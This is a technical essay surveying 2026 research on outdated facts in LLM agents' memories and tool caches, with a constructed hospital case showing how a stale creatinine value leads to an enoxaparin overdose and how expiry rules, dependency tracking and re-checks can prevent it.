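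More recent models seem better at finding out the time. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) tested agents that had a clock tool and resumed a conversation after a pause. Four reasoning models checked the clock in 157 of 168 replies when the user's message gave no date, and in 30 of 168 when it did. A fifth model, qwen3-vl-plus, checked it in 1 of 42 replies. An agent that checks the clock still has to decide whether a cached value is old enough to need refreshing.

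Agents built on late-2026 models still make timing mistakes. *Words to World* (2026) tested them in a simulated home that keeps changing while they work. Of 15 tasks with timing requirements, Claude Code with Opus 5 met all the requirements in 10. OpenAI's Codex did so in 8, both with Astra and with Sol. The tasks also test scheduling, so the failures do not all come from relying on old observations.

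Even if calls are free, an agent needs to notice which results are out of date, because unnecessary refreshes can lower its success rate. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026), making an agent refresh its view of the environment raised its success rate by 13.4 percentage points when its observations were stale, but lowered it by 9.0 points when they were current.

### Seeing that new evidence overrides an old fact

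Sometimes the agent has already read about a change that makes an old fact wrong. Suppose its memory contains a note that a patient swallows tablets without difficulty, and a nurse then records that a surgeon has fitted a feeding tube. Nobody corrects the earlier note, and it may not expire for weeks. The agent has to work out that the tube makes the note unreliable.

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested this with 400 conflicts hidden in long everyday conversations. In one, a user who cycles to work every day mentions months later that he has broken his leg. The researchers asked three questions about each conflict:

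- A direct question asks whether the user still cycles to work.
- A question with a false premise assumes that he does and asks for a bicycle maintenance plan. The model should point out the mistake.
- A practical question asks for this week's commute plan without mentioning the bicycle or the leg. The model should not suggest cycling.

The table shows the share of good answers for some of the systems. LightMem is a memory system, and CUPMEM is the researchers' own design. Both used the small model GPT-4o-mini.

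| System | Direct question | False premise | Practical question | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| CUPMEM | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

Most systems did worst when the question itself contained the outdated fact. This matters in a hospital, where a doctor working from memory might ask when the next 5-milligram tablet is due, not knowing that a colleague has stopped the drug.

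Indirect conflicts were harder than direct ones. A conflict is direct when both facts concern the same thing, as when a user who lives in Seattle sets up utilities for a new flat in Portland. It is indirect when one fact affects the other only through its consequences, as when a user who cycles breaks a leg. On direct questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 92% for direct conflicts and 69% for indirect ones.

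LightMem's errors show that retrieving the new evidence is not enough to ensure a correct answer. It retrieved the evidence for 77.5% of the false-premise questions but answered 99% of those incorrectly. Part of the problem arose earlier. When the new evidence entered memory, LightMem found the matching old entry in 60.5% of cases, but it classified only 3.3% of these entries as needing an update.

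CUPMEM does more at this earlier step. When new evidence arrives, a language model reviews the old entries it might affect, including those on related subjects. For each entry, the model either keeps it, marks it outdated, replaces it or labels the current state unknown. The system then bases its answers only on entries still active. CUPMEM raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0% but still failed most of the practical questions.

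Some of the expected answers in STALE are debatable. In one, a user who has grown used to life in Portland later mentions that dry heat drove a bark scorpion indoors and into a boot. The test treats this as evidence that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could also be on holiday. In a medical setting, the agent should often check whether the old fact still holds after such a clue, rather than assume a new one.

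The Gemini and GPT-5.4 models date from early 2026, so current models may score higher.

### Outdated values in patient records

*MedCache* (Chan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested memory methods on real hospital records with the names removed. Its benchmark, LEMMA-Bench, has 188 multiple-choice questions about 91 patients. On average, each patient's records span 5.8 years and contain 2,125 laboratory measurements. The main comparison used the open model Qwen 3.6-35B-A3B, and the researchers repeated some tests with Mistral-24B.

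They sorted the errors into three classes: using outdated evidence, missing the evidence and making something up. Outdated evidence was the largest class for every system except MemGPT, which more often missed the evidence. In the table, I multiplied each system's error rate by the share of its errors that used outdated evidence to estimate how often it gave an outdated answer.

| Memory method | Correct answers | Share of errors from outdated evidence | Outdated answers, share of all questions |
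|---|---|---|---|
| Full record in the prompt | 70.5% | 54.9% | 16% |
| Zep | 73.1% | 72.1% | 19% |
| Mem0 | 38.1% | 59.9% | 37% |
| MemGPT | 61.1% | 40.7% | 16% |
| MDAgents | 86.2% | 79.7% | 11% |
| ClinicalAgents | 91.5% | 57.2% | 5% |

MDAgents, which can consult several model "experts" about one question, had the highest share of errors that were outdated answers. But it made few errors overall, so it gave outdated answers less often than a model with the full record in its prompt.

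The rows for Zep, Mem0 and MemGPT show results for simplified versions that the researchers wrote, not for the products themselves. Their version of Zep kept every fact and chose 20 by matching keywords, whereas the real Zep also tracks when each fact was valid. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the products handle outdated facts.

One question was about a patient's most recent partial thromboplastin time, a measure of how long blood takes to clot. The correct answer was 38.6 seconds, but the full-record method, Mem0 and Zep all gave 102.8 seconds, an earlier result from the same hospital stay. Doctors use this test to adjust the dose of the blood thinner heparin, and the two values could lead them to change it in opposite directions. The wrong answer would be hard to spot because it was a real result for the right patient.

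Chan and colleagues propose a remedy called MedCache, which curates facts about a patient and, despite its name, does not cache tool results. It converts the patient's record into separate facts, each with its source, when the event happened, when the information became available and the period for which it is valid. For each question, it selects the facts valid at that point and keeps earlier values where a trend matters. It groups facts by medical specialty and passes the relevant groups to one or more models.

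MedCache answered 93.6% of the questions correctly, only about four questions more than ClinicalAgents, but it used less than a third as much input text. In a separate run without the validity check, accuracy on the 46 questions that combine several dates fell from 93.5% to 71.7%, a difference of ten questions, so the check probably helps.

Selecting facts can also remove information that a question needs. On two other sets of questions about clinical notes, MedCache scored 63.2% and 44.0%, while a model that read the full notes scored 75.2% and 82.3%.

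### Having the current value but not using it

Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, measured what agents do with the facts they remember and how much the memory costs. Their agents worked on customer support, IT operations and personal-assistant tasks across several sessions. In the hardest tasks, one session set a value such as a refund amount, a later session changed it, and the last session required the new value.

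One set of tests used gpt-4.1-mini with a memory that retrieves text by similarity. The correct value was in the retrieved text in 55 cases, but the agent acted on it in only 30. The true figure may be slightly higher than 30, because the automatic check missed some values that the agent had reformatted.

The retrieved text could also contain the old value, with nothing to show which value was newer. The agent sometimes chose the old value, averaged the two or asked the user. Even when no values had been updated, an agent with the full transcript in its prompt had trouble with tasks that required several facts, and failed to use at least one of them in up to half of cases.

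The type of memory made a large difference when values changed. Mishra and Mishra tested gpt-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on all three kinds of work. Similarity retrieval succeeded 30% to 95% of the time, and three runs of the same customer-support test with gpt-4.1-mini gave 45%, 90% and 75%. A store that overwrites old facts succeeded 70% to 100% of the time, and a summary that a model rewrites after each session succeeded 80% to 100% of the time. A full transcript worked every time, but on easy tasks the most economical memory gave 2.7 to 3.9 times as much extra success per dollar.

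The pattern was similar for a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, which the researchers tested only on customer support. It succeeded in 75% of tasks with similarity retrieval and in all of them with the fact store or the summary. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in only 75% even with the full transcript. It quoted the correct refund but asked for a supervisor's confirmation, because the record contained no proof that anyone had authorised the change. The test counts this as a failure, although a shop might prefer that the model ask for confirmation.

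Mishra and Mishra also planted outdated records in the customer-support agent's memory. At a contamination rate of 30%, the higher of the two tested, success fell by 25 percentage points for a memory that combined the fact store with similarity retrieval. This was the only statistically reliable loss. With the fact store alone, success fell by 20 points when a language model extracted the facts, but by at most 5 points in an earlier version that used fixed patterns, which rejected the corrupted records. Mishra and Mishra did not report how often agents checked a value before acting on it.

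### Old and new values side by side

An outdated fact can mislead a model even in a very short prompt. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models four numbered statements and told them that higher-numbered statements were newer and replaced lower-numbered ones. When the prompt contained the newest fact and three unrelated statements, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B answered all 74 questions correctly. The researchers then replaced one unrelated statement with the old version of the fact. Accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and in all 50 errors the model gave the old value.

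The updates in this test often contradict general knowledge. One of them names Thomas Kyd instead of Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*. The models may therefore have relied on what they learned in training, and the effect could be smaller for a laboratory value they have never seen.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) used real facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. It compared two memories. For each question, both listed the same statement first, and in 98.9% of cases that statement was the current fact. One memory also kept the older versions and listed them below it. The table shows how often two models answered correctly.

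| Model | Old versions removed | Old versions included, no dates | Old versions included, with years |
|---|---|---|---|
| qwen2.5:14b | 98.3% | 32.7% | 98.3% |
| glm-4.6 | 97.9% | 68.4% | 95.7% |

Adding the year almost eliminated the problem, whereas timestamps helped only a little in TicToc, probably because the two tests require different judgements. A model can choose between two dated statements by comparing the years, but judging whether a single dated value still holds requires knowing how quickly such values change. An agent that gets a creatinine value from a tool-result cache has to make this second, harder judgement, because the cache returns one value and any newer one is still in the laboratory system.

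### Letting software choose the current value

Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness*, argue for settling conflicts with a fixed rule. They cite results on MemoryAgentBench, the source of the numbered facts that Poikarayil and colleagues used. The benchmark's prompt, as given in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (2025), states that newer facts have higher numbers. Even so, the best published system correctly answered 54% of questions that needed one fact, and none correctly answered more than 7% of those that needed several. Once software has the right facts, it can compare their numbers without error.

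*Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (2026) reports that a simple rule, under which the latest statement overrides earlier ones, solved 642 of 800 such questions. An agent using GPT-4o-mini and keyword search answered only 41.6% of those 642 correctly. Poor retrieval explains only part of the gap, since the agent still scored just 52.8% on the 496 questions for which it had retrieved every statement the rule used.

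The benefit of the rule itself is harder to measure because, as Poikarayil and colleagues note, Reddy and Challaram's comparison also changed the prompt, the format and a setting that controls randomness. *MemTxn* (2026) is a cleaner test because it kept the prompt the same and changed only which versions of a fact the model could see. On five models, this raised a score for overlap with the correct answer by 17 to 24 points over similarity retrieval.

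A rule can still fail if the software groups the wrong facts together. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) found that dropping superseded facts worked well for questions that depended on a single fact. But when a model wrongly grouped facts about different things, the software kept only the newest and deleted others needed to answer the question. In a hospital, such an error could replace a creatinine result with a new potassium result. Marking old facts as superseded is safer than deleting them, because someone can reverse the mistake.

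Marking facts as out of date helps only if the software uses the marks. Murshed found that Graphiti, an open-source memory system, correctly marked 157 of 179 superseded facts, but its default search did not use the marks. The current fact came first for only 34.7% of questions. When Murshed changed the search to put valid facts first, this rose to 83.3%.

The latest entry may also be wrong. If a laboratory files Monday's delayed result after Tuesday's, a rule based on filing time would choose Monday's. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a more cautious rule that leaves some conflicts undecided, so somebody has to resolve them afterwards. Compared with always accepting the latest entry, the rule reduced wrong overwrites by 67.8% on one set of questions and 45.3% on another.

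Software is therefore the better choice for comparing dates and marking replaced values, provided that it uses the time the blood sample was taken and not just the time the result was filed. But a rule that compares creatinine values would not connect a feeding tube with a note about tablets. A model may notice such a connection, so a developer could let it request a fresh result before the time to live runs out, but never extend that time. If the model misses a warning sign, the software still refreshes the value on schedule.

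## How an outdated value spreads through a multi-step analysis

Software can fetch a new laboratory value when the stored one expires, but the agent may already have used the old value to calculate a dose or write a note. Fetching the new value doesn't correct that dose or note. The following case shows how one outdated result can affect later steps. The patient, the dates and the agent's notes are invented, but the formula and the dosing rules are real.

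### A constructed case

A 70-year-old man who weighs 72 kilograms is in hospital. On Monday an agent looks up his creatinine, which is 1.0 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). It then uses the Cockcroft-Gault formula to estimate his creatinine clearance, the volume of blood that his kidneys clear of creatinine each minute. For a man, with age in years and weight in kilograms, the calculation is:

```
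clearance = (140 - age) × weight / (72 × creatinine)

Monday:     (140 - 70) × 72 / (72 × 1.0) = 70 mL/min
Wednesday:  (140 - 70) × 72 / (72 × 2.5) = 28 mL/min
```

The agent calculates a creatinine clearance of 70 millilitres per minute and saves the note "kidney function adequate". Early on Wednesday the laboratory files a new creatinine result of 2.5, which would give a clearance of 28, but nobody asks the agent to recalculate.

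Later that morning a doctor finds a blood clot in a deep vein of the patient's leg and asks the agent for a dose of enoxaparin, a blood thinner that can cause serious bleeding if the dose is too high. The drug's US label, Sanofi-Aventis' *ENOXAPARIN SODIUM injection, for subcutaneous and intravenous use* (2026), lists 1 mg per kilogram of body weight every 12 hours as a standard treatment dose. For patients whose creatinine clearance is below 30, it lists the same amount only once a day.

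| Step on Wednesday | What the agent writes, relying on its note | What Wednesday's creatinine implies |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the dose | 72 mg every 12 hours | 72 mg once a day |
| Check the dose | No adjustment for kidney function | Lower dose, because clearance is below 30 |
| Write the summary | "Kidney function adequate, enoxaparin dose checked" | "Kidney function falling, enoxaparin dose reduced" |

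If the doctor accepts the agent's proposal, the patient gets 144 mg a day, twice the recommended amount. The summary is dated Wednesday, so later readers may assume that the statement about his kidneys is also from Wednesday. If another agent stores that statement, Monday's finding gets a newer date even though no one has rechecked it.

Even 28 is probably too high. The formula assumes that creatinine is steady, but when the kidneys suddenly fail, creatinine takes time to build up in the blood. *The value of kinetic glomerular filtration rate estimation on medication dosing* explains that estimates can therefore be higher than true kidney function while the injury develops, leading to overdosing, and lower than it during recovery, leading to underdosing. *GFR estimation is complicated by a high incidence of non-steady-state serum creatinine* reports that a newer formula, CKD-EPI, can lag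 behind true kidney function by up to three days.

Suppose the laboratory had also measured a creatinine of 1.8 on Tuesday. The formula would have given an estimated clearance of 39, above the limit of 30, although the patient's true clearance might already have been below the limit. An agent with the current value could still have chosen the full dose. The agent also needs Monday's result of 1.0 to see that creatinine is rising, and it loses that result if its memory overwrites old values.

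### Why nothing looks wrong

Like the summary of a compacted transcript, the note "kidney function adequate" has lost its numbers and its date. It also doesn't specify what the kidneys were adequate for. At a clearance between 50 and 80, the enoxaparin label recommends no change of dose but frequent monitoring for signs of bleeding. A careful reader who saw the value of 70 would have known to start this monitoring on Monday, but could not have known it from the word "adequate".

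A better note would be "clearance 70 mL/min by Cockcroft-Gault, from creatinine 1.0 in Monday's 8:00 sample". It is longer, but it lets software compare the sample's date with that of the latest creatinine result, which is safer than relying on the model to detect a newer one.

The later steps all rely on one note, but a busy doctor might count the agreement between the proposed dose, the dose check and the summary as three separate assessments. If three checks each had an independent 2% chance of being wrong, all three would be wrong together about once in 125,000 cases. When they share an input that is outdated 2% of the time, they are all wrong together in one case in 50. Adding more checks that read the same note would not lower that rate.

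An analysis can also use the same input in more than one step. Suppose the creatinine of 2.5 is current, but the hospital's record still shows the patient's old weight of 90 kilograms. The formula then gives a clearance of 35, so the agent does not choose the lower dose. It also multiplies the dose by the wrong weight and proposes 90 mg twice a day, a total of 180 mg instead of the recommended 72 mg. Using the wrong weight in only one of these steps would have caused a smaller error.

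A further problem arises when an agent combines results from different times. Suppose the patient's potassium was a normal 4.2 on Monday and a dangerous 5.9 on Wednesday. The agent takes creatinine from its cache and potassium from the laboratory:

| | Creatinine | Potassium | What the pair suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's sample | 1.0 | 4.2 | Nothing unusual |
| Wednesday's sample | 2.5 | 5.9 | Failing kidneys that no longer remove enough potassium |
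| What the agent sees | 1.0 | 5.9 | High potassium with healthy kidneys |

The agent sees a combination of results that the patient never had at any one time. It might suspect a damaged blood sample or a drug that raises potassium, and suggest repeating the test while the kidneys get worse. Both numbers are real results for the right patient, so checking each against the record would reveal no error. A developer can prevent this mix-up by having the tool return all results from one blood sample together, or by limiting how far apart in time the inputs to one conclusion may be.

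### When a derived finding expires

Suppose the software does refresh the creatinine value on Wednesday morning. The cache now holds 2.5, but the agent's memory still contains "kidney function adequate". When the doctor asks for a dose, the agent may retrieve the note, which seems to answer the question, and never look up creatinine. The same can happen inside a tool-result cache if it stores the output of a calculation separately from its inputs.

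The limits on the two entries can then add up. Suppose a cache keeps creatinine for 60 seconds and the output of a clearance calculator for 300 seconds:

```
  0 s   software fetches creatinine
 59 s   calculator uses the stored creatinine; cache saves the clearance
 60 s   creatinine expires
 61 s   another step fetches creatinine and gets a new value
359 s   clearance expires
```

For almost five minutes, the cache holds both the new creatinine and a clearance calculated from the old one. By the end of that time, the old creatinine is 359 seconds old, about six times the limit the developer set for it. If the software calculates a dose just before the clearance expires, and the cache keeps that dose for 300 seconds too, the agent could get a dose based on creatinine almost 11 minutes old, even though each entry stayed within its own limit.

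A derived finding should therefore expire no later than the first of its inputs:

```
expires_at(finding) = earliest of:
    expires_at(input 1), expires_at(input 2), ...
    the finding's own limit, if it has one
```

In the example, the clearance would expire at 60 seconds instead of 359, only one second after the software calculated it. This protects the patient but saves almost no work. If the developer makes the software fetch a new creatinine value just before the calculation, the software can reuse the clearance for the full 60 seconds.

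The Cockcroft-Gault formula always gives a creatinine clearance of 70 for a 70-year-old man who weighs 72 kilograms and has a creatinine of 1.0, but the claim that this particular patient has a clearance of 70 can become false. A developer can therefore cache the calculator's results indefinitely if the cache key contains the age, weight and creatinine, and the agent fetches these values each time. A result cached under the patient's number alone needs an expiry time.

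A calculated result depends on its formula as well as its data. The National Kidney Foundation's *Cockcroft-Gault Equation for Estimating Creatinine Clearance* recommends that doctors stop using this formula for decisions about drugs and switch to newer estimates of kidney function. One reason is that laboratories now measure creatinine about 12% lower on average than before they standardised their tests, so clearances calculated today come out higher than those in the older studies behind many dosing rules. If a hospital follows this advice, it may need to recalculate a stored clearance even without a new blood test.

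A dated finding such as "creatinine was 1.0 on Monday" is still true on Wednesday, unless the laboratory corrects the result. An agent that stores dated findings and derives conclusions from them as needed has fewer notes to invalidate than one that stores conclusions in the present tense.

The expiry rule limits how old an input can get, but an input can still change before it expires. As with a list that covers a whole ward, the risk grows with the number of inputs. With one change a day and a one-hour time to live, 2.05% of hits on a single value are stale, as calculated earlier. For a summary built on 20 such values, each equally and independently likely to be stale, the chance that at least one is stale is:

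```
1 - (1 - 0.0205)^20 = 0.34
```

If a hospital accepts a 2% risk that any one value is outdated, a summary that uses 20 values has a 34% risk of including at least one outdated value. The risk is about 10% with 5 values and about 65% with 50. To reduce the risk for 20 values to 2%, the developer would have to cut the time to live from an hour to about three minutes.

Real inputs are rarely independent, because one blood sample can update many results at once. In the extreme case, the agent fetches all 20 values together and they all change together. The chance that any value is stale is then 2.05%, but if one is stale, all 20 are. The average number of stale inputs is about 0.4 per summary, the same as with independent inputs.

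### One wrong argument at the start

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) measured how often a bad value in an early step leads to a wrong final answer, using simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. Each model did the same task twice. In one run, after the model wrote its first tool call, the software replaced one argument with a wrong value that the tool would accept, such as Manchester for London, a different patient number or a date moved by 180 days. The tool then ran with the wrong argument, and the agent continued with the result.

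Because the tools were simulated, Gurram could calculate what they should have returned. A program without any language model then checked the calls, their arguments, any changes the agent had made and the values in its answer. The table shows the results for 1,085 pairs of runs with seven models.

| | Errors without the wrong argument | Errors with it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 52.4% | 74.5% | 22.0 points |
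| Pairs where the altered run had no failed calls | 26.3% | 71.0% | 44.7 points |

The second row covers the 376 pairs in which the agent made at least one call in the altered run and every call passed the tool's checks. This is closer to a stale cache hit, which also looks like a successful call. Of the 277 tasks in this group that the agent had solved without interference, it got 186 wrong in the altered run. The overall increase is smaller partly because in 351 pairs the agent ran no tool in either run. Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly ever used its tools, so the wrong argument had almost no effect on it. Gurram selected the second group by what happened in the altered runs, so its 44.7-point increase describes those runs and is not a clean causal estimate.

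Agents rarely recovered. Across all pairs, 286 answers changed from right to wrong. In 157 of these, the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument. In 152 of those 157, the model had originally written the correct argument but received the result for a different one and used it.

Reviewing the final answers would have revealed little of this. A panel of three language models judged the same runs and found that errors increased by only 2.5 points, which could be due to chance. In the group without failed calls, it found an increase of 9.6 points instead of 44.7. The judges compared each answer with a short description of the task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which didn't contain the correct value. They also marked about two-thirds of all answers wrong, whether or not anyone had tampered with the run. Judges who had seen the correct tool results might have done much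 better. A doctor who reads "kidney function adequate, enoxaparin dose checked" without opening the laboratory record similarly lacks the value needed to check the statement.

Gurram tested a monitor that stops an agent after its second failed call. It didn't help catch wrong arguments, because a wrong argument that the tool accepts produces no error message. The monitor stopped 3.2% of runs with a wrong argument and 3.5% of runs of the same tasks without one.

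The experiment tested wrong values rather than outdated ones. A patient's outdated creatinine result is usually closer to the current value than another patient's would be, so it probably does less damage, but it may also be harder to notice.

The models were mostly old, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, and the software around them did not show them which arguments each tool took. Correcting this nearly doubled GPT-4o mini's accuracy. Newer models might recover more often, but within this group, the model with the fewest errors, o3-mini, was not clearly more resistant. Its error rate rose from 22.9% to 57.1%, although it had only 35 pairs.

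### Keys that include earlier steps

To correct a derived finding, software needs to know what the agent derived it from. Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, propose a method that they call execution lineage. The developer divides the work into steps and declares which earlier steps each one may use. The software saves each step's output under a key:

```
key(step) = hash(the step's specification,
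                 its inputs,
                 the keys of the steps it depends on)
```

Since each key contains the keys of the earlier steps, one change alters the keys of all the steps that depend on it and no others. The software runs those steps again and reuses the rest. In the constructed case, the keys might be:

```
key(lookup)    = hash("latest creatinine", patient 42)
key(clearance) = hash(formula, age 70, weight 72, key(lookup))
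key(dose)      = hash(dosing rule, weight 72, key(clearance))
key(summary)   = hash(summary instructions, key(dose))
```

If the hospital replaces the formula or a nurse corrects the patient's weight, the software recalculates the clearance, the dose and the summary, but doesn't repeat the laboratory query or a separate review of his allergies. The method can repeat more work than necessary. A new formula that gave exactly the same clearance would still lead to a new dose calculation, because the key for the dose contains the key for the clearance rather than the clearance itself.

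Rosen and Rosen, who work for the company ThruWire, tested their own design. They had GPT-5.2 update a policy memo about whether a health system should offer more remote appointments. They compared their method with two ordinary agents, both of which received the old memo and the current sources. One of these agents was also told what had changed. Each version did two tasks, three times each.

In the first task, the change concerned staff recruitment and should not have affected the memo. Execution lineage left the memo unchanged in all three runs, while both ordinary agents rewrote it every time. The agent given information about the change added recruitment material to the memo in all three runs, and the other did so in two. Execution lineage also needed less input, at 382 tokens (pieces of text) compared with about 11,700.

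In the second task, someone edited the recommendation criteria, an intermediate document, to require that the expansion not increase costs in its first year. All three versions put the new condition into the final memo, but only execution lineage kept the memo consistent with the other working documents. It scored 1.0 for consistency, while the ordinary agents scored 0.5. It took 74 seconds, about twice as long as the ordinary agents, because it rebuilt the affected documents one after another.

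The second result is more relevant to patient records. An agent could correct the enoxaparin dose but leave "kidney function adequate" in its memory, where it would find it during the next task. The agent would still pass a test that checked only the dose.

These tests are weak evidence for the method's general value because they cover only one kind of document, one model and three runs per task. The execution-lineage version also received a correct map of the dependencies and a plan of what to redo, which the ordinary agents did not. The result in the first task follows almost directly from the design, since the software reuses any document whose key has not changed. The tests show how the software performs when the map is correct, but they did not measure how often developers would produce a correct one.

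### Passing doubt from one memory to the next

An agent's memory seldom has such neatly declared steps. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, apply a similar idea to stored notes. Their system links each memory to the ones that depend on it and gives every memory one of four states:

- **Active:** the agent can rely on it now.
- **Needs verification:** something that supports it has changed.
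- **Historical only:** it is useful mainly for questions about the past.
- **Superseded:** newer evidence has directly replaced it.

When new evidence arrives, a language model compares it with up to six stored memories and picks out those that the evidence updates or contradicts. Fixed rules then update the status of memories linked to these, directly or indirectly. In the constructed case, Wednesday's creatinine of 2.5 would supersede Monday's 1.0. The note "kidney function adequate", which the 1.0 supports, would need verification. A dose the agent had chosen based on that note would be marked historical only.

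PACMI keeps the original text, so the agent can still explain why it chose Monday's dose. In the tests, a simpler system that had a language model rewrite outdated memories answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly, because it had overwritten the answers.

The states affect which memories the agent retrieves. For a question about the present, the system adds 0.12 to the relevance score of an active memory and 0.04 to that of one that needs verification. It subtracts 0.10 for historical memories and 0.22 for superseded ones. An outdated memory can therefore still reach the model if it matches the question closely. In the tests, 34% of the memories retrieved for questions about the present were outdated or depended on something outdated, though each was labeled with its state. For a drug dose, it would be safer to block such memories until someone has checked them.

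Before the agent answers, a separate step checks whether the question itself assumes an outdated fact. If it does, the software adds both the old fact and the current one to the prompt.

Wang and colleagues tested PACMI on 100 constructed cases with three questions each, about subjects such as people's homes, work projects and investments. PACMI gave 3 wrong answers out of 300, compared with 29 for the best alternative. Turning off the feature that passes doubt between memories raised the errors from 3 to 11, which is suggestive but weak evidence that the feature improves answers (p = 0.057). Turning off the check for outdated assumptions had a much larger effect, raising errors from 3 to 50 on the 100 questions that contained such an assumption.

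Passing doubt on to dependent notes may have mattered little because the cases were small. Each had six old memories and one new fact, and the agent retrieved up to five items, so it saw the new fact almost every time. A patient's record can hold thousands of results, and the one that undermines a note could easily be missing from the prompt. Labels on dependent notes should be more useful with records that large, but the researchers have not tested this.

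The cases also made the links easy to follow, because each contained one chain of three memories and a change to the first always made the other two unreliable. The tests therefore could not show whether PACMI marks too much as doubtful. In a hospital, an early value would often change without affecting the final recommendation. For example, a rise in creatinine from 1.0 to 1.1 lowers the patient's clearance from 70 to 64 but leaves the recommended enoxaparin dose unchanged. If every such change sends a dose back for checking, staff may start approving doses without checking them.

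### Where the links and the news come from

Both systems need someone to supply the links. The developer declares them in execution lineage, and the researchers wrote them into the data for the PACMI tests. The researchers say that working out the links from ordinary notes is an unsolved problem.

In an agent's normal loop, the model can draw on anything in its prompt, so it is hard to know which earlier results it used. The software could treat the whole prompt as input to each new note. This would make the expiry rule safe but nearly useless, since one heart rate reading with a 60-second limit would make every later note expire within a minute. The software could instead ask the model to list the results it used, but the model may leave some out. Links are most reliable when calculations run as ordinary code, because the software can record exactly which values went in. This is a good reason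 to have a program calculate the clearance and compare it with the dosing limit, and to use the model only to explain the result.

Neither system automatically detects that the laboratory has filed a new result. The keys above depend only on the wording of the query and the patient's number, with no clock or expiry time. Both are the same on Wednesday as on Monday, so the software would reuse the old 1.0 and everything derived from it. Rosen and Rosen's definition of a reproducible run also takes the tools' outputs as fixed.

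PACMI has the same limitation for a different reason. It starts working when new evidence reaches it, and the researchers supplied that evidence in the tests. If the agent doesn't query the laboratory on Wednesday and the laboratory sends no notice, Monday's creatinine value and the note about the patient's kidneys both stay active.

The software needs an expired time to live or a change notice to mark the first value as outdated, and it can then follow the links to mark the results that depend on it. Suppose the laboratory system sends a notice when it files the new creatinine of 2.5. The software marks Monday's creatinine as unusable, then follows the links and marks the clearance and the note as well. When the doctor asks for a dose three hours later, the agent finds no usable note, runs the query and gets a clearance of 28. If the notice arrives after a nurse has given the first injection,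 a second injection is due 12 hours after the first. Marking the stored dose as outdated won't stop that injection, so the software also has to alert someone who can change the order.

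## Checking stored findings again before relying on them

Marking a stored finding as doubtful protects a patient only if a person or system then checks it. Different checks catch different errors. Even a value that has just passed a check can change before the agent acts on it.

### What each check can catch

Suppose an agent has stored a patient's low potassium value of 3.1 and is about to order a potassium infusion. The infusion could be dangerous if the patient's potassium has since returned to normal. The agent, or the software around it, can check the value in four ways.

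| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Read the source again | A value that has changed, or a newer one that the stored result lacks | A mistake in the source itself |
| Confirm the patient, test, sample time and status | Another patient's value, the wrong test, an old sample, a preliminary or withdrawn result | A wrong value with the right labels |
| Recompute a derived finding from new inputs | Outdated inputs and slips in arithmetic | A faulty formula or program |
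| Seek independent evidence, such as a new blood sample | Swapped samples and faulty tools | Errors that both sources share |

As with a retried order, the new read has to bypass the cache.

The status matters because laboratories sometimes release results early or withdraw them later. In FHIR, HL7's standard for exchanging health records, each result has a status such as "preliminary", "final", "corrected" or "entered-in-error", which means that the laboratory has withdrawn the result. Corrections are rare. *Errors within the total laboratory testing process*, a review, cites an analysis in which 0.01% of reported results needed one. But only 58% of those cases had a record that the laboratory had told the responsible person, so an agent cannot assume that a doctor will pass the correction on.

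A result can also move between records. *Factors influencing digital review of pathology test results in an inpatient setting* reports that 7.69% of about 1.77 million abnormal results moved to another record when staff merged duplicates. Before such a merge, an agent that searches under only one of a patient's record numbers could miss the newest result.

Laboratories also check a result's plausibility by comparing it with the same patient's previous one, which is called a delta check. *Estimation of change limits (deltacheck) in clinical laboratory* gives change limits of −17% and +21% for albumin, a blood protein, so a 40% fall would prompt a closer look. A delta check can expose a swapped sample, but a stale value will usually pass because it was plausible when the laboratory filed it. Only a new sample can settle some doubts. *National recommendations of the Working Group for Postanalytics*,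 a set of Croatian guidelines, advises laboratories that withdraw a wrong result to analyse a new sample if possible.

Repeating an analysis with the same tool is weak evidence that the result is right, because the tool may repeat its mistake. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 plan and run an analysis of eye-clinic data nine times, each in a separate session. One step selected the eyes that qualified for a comparison. The right number was 5,978, but seven of the nine runs got 5,794, so a majority vote would have confirmed the wrong number. In at least six of those seven runs, the code had left out eyes with values exactly at a cut-off. When the researchers supplied a detailed plan, seven of the eight completed runs selected the right number of eyes.

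### MedToolFault: making the tools fail on purpose

*MedToolFault and MedGuard* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measures how much such checks help agents that work with patient records. MedToolFault is a test in which tools fail in controlled ways. MedGuard is software that sits between the agent and its tools and checks what the tools return.

The test has 300 tasks, built from ten templates on an existing simulated record system. The researchers used 45 for development and 255 for testing, and 60 of the test tasks require the agent to change a record. Each model did the test tasks without faults and then in 806 combinations of task and fault.

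| Fault | What the agent gets | What MedGuard does | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed interface | The server rejects a search term that it has renamed | Looks up the new name and repairs the request | 152 |
| Temporary failure | A service error | Retries a limited number of times | 255 |
| Stale evidence | An old observation | Reads the authoritative record again | 71 |
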